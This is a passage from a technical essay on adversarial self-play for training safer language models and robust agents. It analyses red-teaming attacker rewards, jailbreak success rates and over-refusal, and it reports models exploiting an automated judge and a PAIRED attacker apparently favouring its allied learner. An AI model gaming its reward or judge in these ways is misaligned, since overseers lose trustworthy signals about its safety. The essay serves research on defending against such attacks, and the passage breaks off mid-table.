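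Some goals depend on the joint outcome. For example, if the attacker earns a bonus whenever it obtains usable instructions, that bonus depends on both the prompt and the answer, so it cannot be moved into g or h. Unless the bonus happens to be proportional to the core reward, the sum no longer splits. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of games between zero-sum and general-sum and solves them through a sequence of zero-sum problems. This can reduce the computation needed to find an equilibrium, but the designer still has to write down the attacker's real goal first.

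### The extra terms in Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward depends only on the judge's label for the attacker's prompt and the kind of seed, not on the defender's answer. The reward therefore belongs in g(x) and passes the test.

It also preserves the safety result. If we ignore the format and KL terms and set every reward value to 1, a perfect defender earns 2 on every prompt, and a faithful attacker always gets its extra point. The value of the matching zero-sum game is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and a defender at equilibrium must earn 2 against every faithful attacker. Because the check compares only labels, a faithful attacker can send any harmful prompt when given a harmful seed and any benign prompt when given a benign one, so the defender must handle every prompt correctly. If the check also required the prompt to keep the seed's topic, the guarantee would be weaker for topics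 missing from the seeds.

The attacker's KL penalty also belongs in g(x), but it narrows the range of attacks. Consider a string of 100 random tokens, each of which the starting model would write with a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.01, an attacker that always sent this string would lose about 13.8 points to the penalty. With the illustrative payoffs, it could gain at most 4 points, by turning a refusal into a harmful answer. The attacker therefore has no incentive to send such strings, and the defender isn't trained on them. Paulus and colleagues, who penalise drift in the same way, accept this limitation. They concentrate on attacks in natural language and point out that filters for improbable text can catch other attacks.

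The defender's own terms are harder to classify. The defender sees the prompt before it answers, so its move y in the formulas is a policy for answering every possible prompt. A term counts as h(y) only if it stays the same whichever prompt the attacker sends. The format reward and the KL penalty can change with the prompt, because the algorithm calculates them on the defender's answer to that prompt. For example, if a prompt causes the defender to break the required format, the defender loses reward and the attacker gains nothing. Strictly speaking, then, the full game is not strategically zero-sum.

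The format reward and the KL penalty may have little practical effect. A defender that always follows the format receives the same format reward every time, which doesn't change either player's best response. At β = 0.01, doubling the probability of an answer lowers the defender's reward by about 0.007 points through the KL penalty, so it would take 577 doublings to outweigh the 4-point difference between a refusal and a harmful answer. These terms are therefore a minor departure from the theory compared with a core reward that misdescribes the attacker's goal.

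### Reading the extra terms as constraints

Liu and colleagues defend the use of their theorem differently. They propose treating the format and faithfulness terms as limits on the policies that each player may use. Both players must keep to the format. The attacker must also remain able to write benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign requests. Within these limits, the players compete only over harm and refusal, and the payoff is exactly zero-sum.

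Nobody can impose such limits exactly on a neural network, so the algorithm penalises violations with strength λ. Liu and colleagues state that the penalised game becomes the constrained game as λ goes to infinity, and that for a large enough finite λ, its solution lies within a bounded error of the constrained equilibrium.

The first part of this argument is sound, since restricting what the players may do leaves a zero-sum game zero-sum. The argument also covers the defender's format reward, which the best-response derivation above cannot. It doesn't cover the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues leave off their list of constraints. Unlike a penalty for breaking a rule, which disappears once the player obeys the rule, a KL penalty disappears only if the model stays as it was before training.

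They also say that the safety theorem "applies verbatim" to the constrained game, which is too strong. The proof compares the defender at equilibrium with one that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. It also needs an attacker that repeatedly sends one harmful prompt, even when its seed is benign, and the faithfulness reward is meant to prevent this. The conclusion still holds if the argument uses a faithful attacker and a defender that refuses only harmful prompts, as in the calculation above. But this further assumes that the model can learn to distinguish harmful from benign prompts perfectly.

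How large λ has to be remains open. Liu and colleagues cite the bound as a standard result about penalty methods and give no figure for the error or the necessary strength. As evidence that their penalties are strong enough, they point out that the defender's answers were harmless in nearly 100% of training games, but this figure measures only the defender's success against its own training partner. Attack programs such as TAP still got past the trained models, so training had not reached the equilibrium the argument is about.

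Even a complete version of the argument would show only that the game is zero-sum, not that real attackers want the opposite of what the defender wants. Whether they do can greatly affect what the defender learns.

### Two attacks and two rewards

These numbers are invented for illustration. As in the first table, the defender scores 1 for a deflection and −1 for harmful compliance or nonsense. The attacker has two ways to disguise a harmful request. The defender responds to attack A with nonsense 90% of the time and to attack B with harmful compliance 30% of the time, and it deflects in all other cases.

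| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's average reward | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Attacker's, if inverted | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Attacker's, if paid 1 for compliance | 0 | 0.3 |

The two attacker rewards rank the attacks in opposite order. The inverted reward favours attack A, which never produces anything harmful, even though an attacker trying to obtain the information would choose attack B.

The corner calculation confirms that the information seeker doesn't fit a zero-sum game. The rows are the defender's present behaviour and a version that always deflects attack A, and the columns are the two attacks. For the defender, the calculation gives −0.8 − 0.4 − 1 + 0.4 = −1.8. For the information seeker, it gives 0 − 0.3 − 0 + 0.3 = 0, because the change in the defender's behaviour makes no difference to the information seeker. γ would then have to be 0, but it must be positive.

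We assume for simplicity that practice against one attack doesn't help against the other. During training with the inverted reward, the attacker sends attack A nearly every time, and the defender gradually learns to deflect it. Attack A remains the attacker's better option until the nonsense rate drops below 30%. By then, the defender's average reward has risen from −0.8 to 0.4, and the training curve looks excellent. But the defender still complies with attack B 30% of the time, as often as before.

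If training continues, the attacker switches to attack B, and the defender can learn to deflect that too. Inversion then only delays the useful practice, though the delay may be long. If the attacker keeps finding new ways to provoke nonsense 90% of the time, each one earns it 0.8 at first, and it has no incentive to switch to attack B until it runs out of them.

The outcome is worse if the defender cannot eliminate its nonsense responses. Suppose its nonsense rate on attack A never falls below 50%. Attack A is then always worth at least 0 to the inverted attacker, and attack B is worth more than 0 only if the defender complies with it over half of the time. At equilibrium, the defender can therefore still comply with attack B 50% of the time, which is more often than before training.

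An attacker rewarded for compliance uses attack B from the start. Reward swapping, the scheme from Paulus and colleagues, rewards the attacker in this way on harmful seeds. The defender learns to deflect attack B, and its rate of harmful compliance falls towards zero. Its nonsense rate on attack A stays at 90%, because this attacker never has a reason to send that attack. If the wording that triggers the nonsense also appears in ordinary users' questions, the designer has to deal with the nonsense in another part of the training.

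## When the attacker wins by making the defender talk nonsense

The invented example of the two attacks illustrates an objection that Paulus and colleagues raise to inverted rewards. It is their explanation for why AdvGame, their system for training an attacker and a defender together, doesn't use them. They want the defender to deflect harmful requests and comply with benign ones. Gibberish does neither, so an attacker with inverted preferences succeeds whenever it makes the defender produce gibberish. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, that training won't get close to an equilibrium, and that the resulting defender won't be robust.

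The instructions for AdvGame's judge show how this could happen. The judge scores an answer from 0 to 10 on how well it deflects. A good deflection gets 8 to 10 and a plain refusal gets 3 to 5. An answer gets 0 to 2 if it complies fully, is unreadable, or ignores the question. In the instructions' examples, a complete answer and an irrelevant answer both get 0. An attacker rewarded for lowering this score can therefore gain as much from an irrelevant answer as from harmful compliance.

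The attacker may also find it easier to get nonsense than harmful information. Safety training teaches a chatbot to withhold harmful information, but that doesn't necessarily help it stay on topic when a prompt is long and muddled. Neither a faithfulness check nor a KL penalty stops the attacker from exploiting this, because a faithful prompt in ordinary English can still get an answer that misses the question.

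### Signs of the problem during training

If an attacker were winning this way in a training run, its reward would stay high, or recover each time the defender learned to handle one source of nonsense. The answers that lost the defender points would be mostly incoherent or off-topic, and attacks from outside the training run would succeed about as often as before. The designer can't detect the problem from the attacker's reward alone, because useless and harmful answers raise it equally. The designer has to read a sample of the losing answers or have a separate classifier sort them.

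Self-RedTeam, whose core reward is inverted, shows little sign of this failure. During training, the attacker's success declined while the defender's answers became more harmless and its refusals more accurate. Liu and colleagues also tested three Qwen models against three outside attack methods, and success rates fell by 31.3% on average. PAIR, an attack program similar to TAP, succeeded on 21.8% of requests against the 14B model before training and 10.8% after. Training helped least against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, whose success rate fell from 88% to 80% on the 7B model.

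One of their measurements, perplexity, is harder to interpret. It measures how badly a model predicts a text. The starting model's perplexity was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on those of an attacker trained alone, which they take as evidence that self-play finds new kinds of attack. But perplexity also rises when prompts become garbled, so a designer worried about nonsense shouldn't treat a high value as a good sign.

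### How much nonsense pays

Self-RedTeam may avoid the worst of the problem because its judge, WildGuard, would probably label nonsense in reply to a harmful prompt as harmless but not a refusal. With every reward value set to 1, the attacker then earns 0 for nonsense, compared with 2 for harmful compliance and −2 for a refusal.

These labels are a guess. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, describes extra training examples for answers that are hard to classify but still coherent, such as one that opens with an unnecessary warning and then helps. A designer can test how the classifier treats incoherent answers by running it on a few hundred of them.

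Even if the guess is right, the attacker can still earn more by causing nonsense when nonsense is much easier to cause than harmful compliance. Suppose the defender refuses whenever an attack fails. An attack that draws nonsense with probability p earns −2 + 2p on average, and one that draws harmful compliance with probability q earns −2 + 4q, so the nonsense attack earns more when p is greater than 2q. At the rates in the two-attack example, 90% and 30%, the nonsense attack earns −0.2 and the harmful attack earns −0.8. Self-RedTeam's attacker would also start with nonsense, but it would switch to the harmful attack once the nonsense rate fell below 60%, instead of 30% as in the earlier example.

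The designer can reduce this incentive by setting r_refusal low relative to r_harm. Turning a refusal into nonsense gains the attacker 2 × r_refusal, while turning it into harmful compliance gains 2 × (r_harm + r_refusal). If r_refusal is a quarter of r_harm, the attacker gains a fifth as much from nonsense as from compliance.

On benign prompts, the attacker gains nothing by causing nonsense, but the reward gives the defender no reason to avoid it either. WildGuard would probably label nonsense there as harmless and not a refusal, which earns the defender its full 2 points. Only the KL penalty and the added chat data discourage nonsense, which fits the drop in conversational quality when Liu and colleagues left the chat data out.

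*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a reward that could remove the attacker's incentive to make the defender talk nonsense. On a harmful request, the defender receives 1 − A, where A is the score for the success of the attack. If nonsense counts as a failed attack, A is 0 and the attacker gains nothing from it. The two scores still sum to 1, but the defender's score now follows from the attacker's goal. The defender has a separate score on benign requests.

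*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses completely separate training signals for the attacker and the defender. A classifier judges whether each attack drew a harmful answer, and the attacker learns from that verdict. The defender learns from pairs of answers in which a short refusal ranks above the harmful answer, and from benign pairs in which a normal answer ranks above a refusal. An attack that produced only nonsense would presumably count as a failure, so the attacker would get no reward and the defender would get no new pair.

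The table compares the three zero-sum ways of scoring a harmful request. For each, it shows the attacker's gain from turning the defender's best answer into nonsense, as a share of its gain from turning that answer into harmful compliance.

| Defender's score | Attacker's gain from nonsense |
|---|---|
| Quality of deflection | About 100% |
| Self-RedTeam's labels, all values 1 | 50% |
| 1 − attack success | 0%, if nonsense counts as failure |

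The damage from inversion therefore depends on how the defender's reward scores outcomes that neither player's goal covers. The objection is strongest against the deflection score that Paulus and colleagues chose for their defender. They report no AdvGame run in which they inverted the attacker's preferences and changed nothing else, so we don't know how badly their defender would have done.

### AdvGame's replacement

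AdvGame uses one test for compliance and one for deflection, and applies them to the two players in opposite ways. This is reward swapping.

| | Defender gets rewarded for | Attacker gets rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed | Better deflection | More compliance |
| Benign seed | More compliance | Better deflection |

A nonsense reply from the defender is neither compliant nor a good deflection, so it earns the attacker a low reward on both harmful and benign seeds. To do well, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one, or the reverse. On harmful seeds, the attacker's reward matches the goal of someone who wants the information. On benign seeds, the attacker serves to train the defender against over-refusal and doesn't represent a realistic adversary.

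The faithfulness check takes priority over both tests, so an unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one, as if its reward were minus infinity. The attacker's instructions define a faithful rewrite. If the seed is harmful, an answer to the new prompt must also answer the seed, which prevents the attacker from making the request harmless. If the seed is benign, an answer to the seed must also answer the new prompt, which prevents the attacker from adding a harmful demand. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, faithfulness earns a fixed bonus, which a large enough gain in other parts of the reward can outweigh.

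AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons, using a pairwise judge that picks the better of two answers. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models compare answers more reliably than they score a single one, because judgments of safety are subjective and the same score can mean different things in different contexts. When they had the judge score each answer alone, rewards during training were higher, but the finished defender let through 30.8% of disguised WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.5% for the pairwise version. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge, and that the same thing happened with a smaller judge, which also gave higher rewards.

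The full rules use the following notation. The seed is s, its class c is either harmful or benign, x and x′ are two prompts, and y and y′ are two answers. P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. For the defender, both answers respond to the same prompt x:

P_def(y ≻ y′ | c, s, x) equals

- P_compliance(y ≻ y′ | s) if x is faithful and the seed is benign
- P_deflection(y ≻ y′ | s) if x is faithful and the seed is harmful
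- 0.5 if x is unfaithful

For the attacker, the judge compares two prompts by the answers they drew:

P_att((x, y) ≻ (x′, y′) | c, s) equals

- P_compliance(y ≻ y′ | s) if both prompts are faithful and the seed is harmful
- P_deflection(y ≻ y′ | s) if both prompts are faithful and the seed is benign
- 1 if only x is faithful
- 0 if only x′ is faithful
- 0.5 if neither is faithful

A value of 0.5 means no preference, and the algorithm learns nothing from the pair. Both rules compare the answers with the original seed, so the attacker can't win by disguising the request from the judge. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer from it whether the request is harmful.

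Comparisons still correspond to rewards under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward R and

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(y) − R(y′)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time. The main version of AdvGame trains with direct preference optimisation, a method that never has to calculate R. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, it minimises

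−log σ( β × [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and π and π₀ give an answer's probability under the model in training and the starting model. This makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and β again controls how far the model drifts. At AdvGame's β of 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's reduces the loss only from 0.693 to 0.626. The attacker uses the same formula, with prompts in place of answers. It is a separate model, because Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request would be unsafe as a defender.

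### One harmful seed and one benign seed

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender answers each faithful prompt twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt by the defender's rule. It then compares the two chosen answers by the attacker's rule to decide which prompt wins. The answers below are invented.

Suppose a harmful seed asks for a phishing email, and both of the attacker's prompts are faithful.

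| | First answer | Second answer | Better deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Gibberish | Off-topic remarks | Off-topic remarks, perhaps |
| Prompt B | Plain refusal | Safety advice that gives away a minor detail | Safety advice |

The judge now compares how much the off-topic remarks and the safety advice comply. The advice complies slightly and the remarks don't comply at all, so prompt B wins and the attacker learns to write more prompts like it. With inverted preferences, prompt A would have won, because its better answer scores at most 2 for deflection while the advice scores 6 or 7.

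If prompt B had drifted to a harmless topic, the defender would not have answered it, and prompt A would have won automatically. Faithful prompts that make the defender talk nonsense can therefore win, but only against unfaithful ones.

The example also shows two weaknesses in how AdvGame scores the defender. Under the judge's instructions, advice that leaks a minor detail scores higher than a plain refusal, so the defender learns to give such advice instead of refusing. Some designers would want the opposite. And if a prompt draws one nonsensical answer and one that complies fully, both belong in the 0 to 2 band. The judge might rate the compliant answer higher, and training would then reinforce harmful behavior. This should be rare when the attacker has no reason to cause nonsense, but a designer could prevent it by scoring compliance below nonsense.

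Suppose a benign seed is a request for a program that reads public government files. The defender answers prompt C once with a complete program and once with a program that has excessive warnings. It answers prompt D, which looks more suspicious, once with a refusal and once with an explanation of public-records law. The defender's rule favours compliance, so the judge picks the complete program for prompt C and, most likely, the explanation for prompt D. The attacker's rule favours deflection, so the explanation beats the program and prompt D wins. Gibberish would not have made prompt D win, because the judge rates unreadable answers as poor deflections.

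From prompt D, the defender learns only that an explanation is better than a refusal. To learn that it should write the program, it has to write one at least occasionally in response to suspicious-looking prompts, so that the judge can prefer that answer.

### Judging the attacker on the defender's better answer

The defender is about to learn to give the better of its two answers more often, so an attack that works only on the worse answer may soon stop working. Rewarding that attack would train the attacker against an already outdated defender. Paulus and colleagues took the idea of not rewarding such attacks from optimistic algorithms for computing equilibria, and describe it as having the attacker play against an improved defender.

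The rule also favours reliable attacks. If a prompt draws harmful compliance 30% of the time and a good deflection otherwise, both answers comply in only 9% of cases, and the judge receives a deflection in the other 91%. If a prompt draws compliance 90% of the time, both answers comply in 81% of cases. When Paulus and colleagues trained without the rule, the defender was only slightly worse, so most of AdvGame's performance must come from other parts of the design.

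### Replacing the attacker with a helper

A designer can also remove the incentive to make the defender talk nonsense by training without an attacker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do this in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) with WaltzRL, which trains two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to cooperate. One copy, the conversation agent, answers the user. The other, the feedback agent, checks whether the answer is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. If it finds a problem, it writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer once.

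The conversation agent's reward R_c is 1 if a judge finds its answer neither unsafe nor over-refusing, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

R_f = α × (R_c after − R_c before) × R_label + λ × R_label + γ × R_format

R_label is 1 if the feedback agent's diagnosis matches the judge's and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. α, λ and γ are the weights of the parts of the reward. If the feedback agent correctly says that an answer is unsafe, in the required format, it earns α + λ + γ when the revision is safe and λ + γ when the revision is still unsafe.

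The feedback agent first trains with all three parts of the reward while the conversation agent stays fixed. Both agents then train together with λ set to 0, because most answers are satisfactory by that stage and the feedback agent could earn the label reward by approving nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues intend the difference in R_c to penalise advice that makes an answer worse, but in this formula the penalty never takes effect. An answer can get worse only if it was satisfactory at first. The feedback agent gives advice on a satisfactory answer only if its diagnosis is wrong, and R_label is then 0, which cancels the penalty. Once λ is 0, nothing else in the reward discourages needless advice. This may be why the feedback agent gave advice on 43.1% of prompts in OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal, after both stages, up from 29.9% after the first stage.

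An incoherent answer would probably earn the conversation agent full reward, since it is neither unsafe nor a refusal. But neither model gains from causing one. The models' general abilities also barely changed. The conversation agent scored 68.0% on a broad knowledge test before training and 68.1% after.

The table shows average rates over three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of benign ones. The filter is Llama Guard 4, a separate model that substitutes a refusal for any answer it classifies as unsafe.

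| System | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama trained alone with reward R_c | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama trained alone, plus filter | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Two cooperating models, untrained | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Training one model alone achieves most of the reduction in over-refusal. The feedback agent mainly improves safety, without the extra refusals that the filter causes. The content of its advice matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained conversation agent a fixed sentence based on the judge's correct diagnosis, the attack success rate fell to 7.0%, but over-refusal fell only to 16.6%. They suggest that a model needs reasons before it will answer a request that looks risky.

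Training the models together also helped. When the conversation agent was kept fixed throughout training, over-refusal was 14.2%, nearly twice WaltzRL's rate. Rewarding the feedback agent for the quality of the final answer instead of its improvement raised the attack success rate to 8.4%, though over-refusal fell slightly.

The designer has to deploy both models, and the feedback agent has to check every answer, but it rarely asks for revisions in ordinary use. On general requests from AlpacaEval, it asked for a revision 6.7% of the time after training, compared with 42.6% before.

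WaltzRL has no adversary to find new attacks during training. Its training prompts come from the fixed collections WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, so it could overfit to them, as Self-RedTeam's defender-only models did to theirs. Encouragingly, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 6.2% on FORTRESS, a collection it didn't train on. Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attack now has to get past two models. But their main safety tests use fixed prompts, so they don't measure how well the pair would resist an attacker that keeps adapting to both.

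## When the attacker makes the task impossible

In robotics and simulated environments, an attacker with an inverted reward can make success impossible as well as provoke bad behaviour. For example, it can hold a robot to the ground so that it can't walk. The defender then gets the same low reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. This is less of a problem for chatbots, which can usually find a good answer even to a misleading prompt.

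### Pushing a simulated robot

Robots often learn in a simulator and then fail in the real world because the simulator has the friction or the robot's weight slightly wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated such errors as extra forces on the robot. Unexpected friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. They reasoned that a policy able to withstand any push should also withstand wrong physics, so their method, RARL, trains an attacker to find the pushes.

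At each time step, both players observe the robot's state and act, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward. The defender trains for a set number of iterations while the attacker stays frozen, then the attacker trains while the defender stays frozen, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker could push only at points the designers chose, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a two-legged walker. It learned to push the hopper sideways in mid-air and to lift it slightly on the ground to reduce its grip.

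Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each robot with RARL and 50 without an attacker, then compared them with no attacker present. With RARL, the best walker's reward was 5,854 instead of 5,418 and the best half-cheetah's was 5,444 instead of 5,093, while the best hopper and the best swimmer did about 1% worse. The average over all 50 runs was higher for all four robots, and the hopper's results varied much less between runs. RARL policies mostly kept more of their reward when the robot's mass or the friction changed. They also did better against a new attacker trained to beat the frozen policy, the test Littman gave his football players.

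These results depend on limiting the attacker's strength. With no force, RARL is ordinary training, and as the limit rises, the defender prepares for worse conditions. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough attacker can always prevent success. The inverted reward gives the attacker no reason to limit its own force, so the designer has to find a suitable limit for each robot.

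Even with a reasonable limit, the attacker can learn faster than the defender and become too aggressive. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by scoring the attacker on the damage it causes divided by the squared size of its pushes. An attacker that doubles the size of its pushes must then cause four times the damage to keep the same score.

### Paying the attacker for regret

A limit on strength is harder to set when the attacker builds the whole environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the attacker builds mazes on a 13 by 13 grid by placing the defender, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. Two walls are enough to seal off a goal in a corner, so any wall limit high enough to allow interesting mazes also allows impossible ones.

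Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner that is allied with the attacker and attempts the same maze as the defender. The attacker's reward is the defender's regret, the gap between the best reward attainable in a situation and the reward that the learner obtained there. The ally's reward stands in for the best attainable one:

regret = U(ally) − U(defender)

where U is a player's total discounted reward in the maze. The attacker and the ally try to increase regret. In practice, both learners attempt each maze several times, and the estimate is the ally's best result minus the defender's average.

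In these mazes, a learner earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T if it reaches the goal at step M, where T is the maximum number of steps, and 0 if it never reaches the goal. The mazes below are invented examples that set T to 250 and leave out discounting.

| Maze | Ally | Defender | Attacker, if inverted | Attacker, if paid regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short detour, ally takes 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
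| Long detour, ally takes 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Open grid, both take 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |

An attacker rewarded for regret gets nothing from the sealed maze, because the ally fails there too. An attacker with the inverted reward gets as much from it as from any other maze the defender fails, and can keep using it because the defender will never learn to solve it. Rewarding regret also produces a curriculum. The short detour gives the most regret at first. Once the defender has learned it, the regret there falls to zero and the long detour becomes the attacker's best choice.

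Much of the theory of zero-sum games still applies to PAIRED. The ally's reward depends on the maze and the ally's policy, not on the defender's. If we treat the attacker and the ally as one player, the ally's reward depends only on that player's own move, so the game is strategically zero-sum. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the pair jointly plays a best response at equilibrium, the defender's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If the two don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the defender does at least as well as the ally in every maze.

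A guarantee about regret can favour a very different policy from a guarantee about reward. Dennis and colleagues give this example, in which success is impossible in the second environment:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 |

An inverted attacker always chooses environment 2, where success is impossible, against policy B, so the defender learns policy A, which never succeeds. A defender that minimises regret learns policy B instead, because policy B's worst regret is 1 and policy A's is 100. Compared with policy A, policy B scores one point less in environment 2 but 100 points more where success is possible.

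### Regret compared with an inverted reward

To test the effect of regret, Dennis and colleagues removed the ally and inverted the attacker's reward. They then tested the defenders on mazes designed by people. Defenders trained with PAIRED solved two difficult mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of attempts. Defenders trained against the inverted attacker solved them in 10% and 0%, and defenders trained on randomly placed walls solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained defenders, so the exact percentages are uncertain. During training, defenders facing the inverted attacker also learned to solve mazes only about as long as those solved by defenders trained on random walls.

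In a second experiment, an attacker twisted the joints of a simulated hopper. Over 300 iterations, the attacker's maximum strength rose from a tenth of the hopper's to the same as the hopper's. After that, the inverted attacker drove the hopper's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's attacker had the same strength but left the task solvable, and the hopper trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

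Later work found the same fault in systems that store training levels and choose which to reuse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training failed when the attacker chose levels to minimise the defender's reward instead of maximising the defender's regret. The paper attributes the failure to the attacker finding levels on which the defender never received any reward.

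*No Regrets* (2024) comes close to isolating unsolvable tasks as the cause. In a simulated navigation task, choosing levels by the defender's failure rate worked very well when every available level was solvable, but poorly when some were not. A designer who can guarantee that every task is solvable may therefore not need regret.

### Letting the defender commit first

A designer chooses the defender's policy before it is tested in real use. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) build this order into training in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. In a Stackelberg game, one player, here the defender, commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The order doesn't matter in simple zero-sum games because of the minimax theorem, but the theorem doesn't generally hold for the parameters of neural networks.

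They also change the attacker's reward to

−α × R + (1 − α) × V*

where R is the defender's total reward and V* is the highest total reward that any defender could get in that environment. They estimate V* by training a separate "oracle" agent there. Setting α to 1 gives an inverted reward, and setting it to 0.5 gives half the regret. At 0, the attacker simply looks for environments in which a high reward is possible. V* depends only on the attacker's move, so although Huang and colleagues call the game general-sum, it would be strategically zero-sum for any α above 0 if both players moved at once.

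A small calculation shows why 0.5 is a natural boundary. Suppose failure is worth 0 to the defender and success is worth 1. The attacker then earns:

| Environment | α = 1 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the defender fails | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The defender succeeds | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

When α is below 1, the attacker's best option is an environment where the defender fails but could succeed, as long as one exists. Once none is left, impossible environments become the attacker's best option again if α is above 0.5.

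This fits Huang and colleagues' results with a simulated moon lander, in which the attacker could delay engine commands by up to ten steps. Landers trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays. Those trained at 0.6 or 1 were too cautious, and those trained at 0 were not robust.

In another task, the defender had to merge onto a highway while the attacker controlled how aggressively another car drove. Within about 20 iterations, the inverted attacker learned to block the lane before the defender could enter it. The defender's reward fell to the minimum and stayed there, and the defender learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With α at 0.5, the defender learned to enter the middle lane and immediately move to the far lane, out of the other car's way. This comparison is less controlled than the lander experiment because the inverted attacker also trained three times as often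 as its defender and the two systems used different learning rules.

The new learning rule takes the attacker's reply into account. Ordinary training improves the defender as if the attacker would stay the same. Huang and colleagues instead follow

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ) × (∂f/∂ψ)

where f is the defender's expected reward, θ stands for the defender's parameters and ψ for those of the attacker's best reply. The second term estimates how the attacker will react to a change in the defender and what this will cost. With α fixed at 0.5, the rule made the lander's training steadier than ordinary alternating updates did. But it needs second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters would have a trillion of them, so large models would need approximations, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement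 Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) likewise found that training became more stable when the learner committed first.

### Estimating regret

Computing regret requires knowing the best attainable reward, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls intractable to compute in general. The accuracy of PAIRED's estimate depends on how well its ally performs. If neither learner can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero, even if the maze is solvable.

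Impossible tasks can prevent learning from the start. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the attacker went through the grid tile by tile and could fill every one. The mazes the defenders solved had an average path length of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. They suspect that the untrained attacker built mostly impossible mazes, so both learners failed everywhere and the attacker couldn't use regret to learn what to change.

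Luck also affects the estimate. If both learners solve the short detour half the time, in 50 steps, the ally's best result is 0.82 and the defender's average is 0.41. The estimated regret is then 0.41, even though the two are equally skilled. Dennis and colleagues found regret so noisy that defenders learned more complex behaviour when only the attacker trained on it and the defenders trained on the ordinary maze reward.

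The ally creates another risk, because the attacker can raise regret by helping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that PAIRED's attacker appeared to tell the two learners apart, pushing the defender harder and making the task easier for its ally. In the published hopper experiment, both learners received identical forces, and the attacker saw only the time step, not the robot's state. These restrictions prevent the attacker from favouring its ally, and other designs need similar ones.

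Some later methods estimate regret without an ally. They compare the defender's expected reward on a level with the highest reward it has obtained there, or look for levels where it did better than it had predicted. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that such predictions can bias the second estimate. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines PAIRED with a store of levels and trains only on those with the highest estimated regret. This partly avoids the difficulty of training the attacker with a single reward, given only after it has placed every wall.

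Researchers also disagree about whether regret selects tasks of the right difficulty. *PACE* (2026) argues that it tends to choose levels beyond the learner's current ability, while Dennis and colleagues argue that it favours the easiest task the defender fails. Dennis and colleagues' argument depends on the defender earning more for faster solutions. If every solved maze earned 1, the short and long detours in the table above would both have a regret of 1, and the attacker would have no reason to start with the easier one.

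### Choosing prompts for language models

The same idea can help choose training prompts. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents eva, in which a "creator" chooses and rewrites prompts for a "solver" to answer. The creator's prompts are meant to make the solver more helpful in general, not to elicit harmful answers.

eva has no ally. The solver answers each prompt several times, a reward model scores the answers, and the gap between the best and the worst score serves as the estimate of regret. (When eva writes new prompts continuously during training, it uses the gap between the best score and the average.) A prompt on which every answer scores 0.1 gets an estimate of zero, like the sealed maze, and so does one on which every answer scores 0.9. The creator picks prompts with a probability proportional to the gap and writes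 variations of them, and the solver trains on the results.

Ye and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, starting from 10,000 prompts. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, after one round of eva with different ways of choosing the prompts to rewrite.

| Prompts that eva favoured | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (training before eva) | 51.6 |
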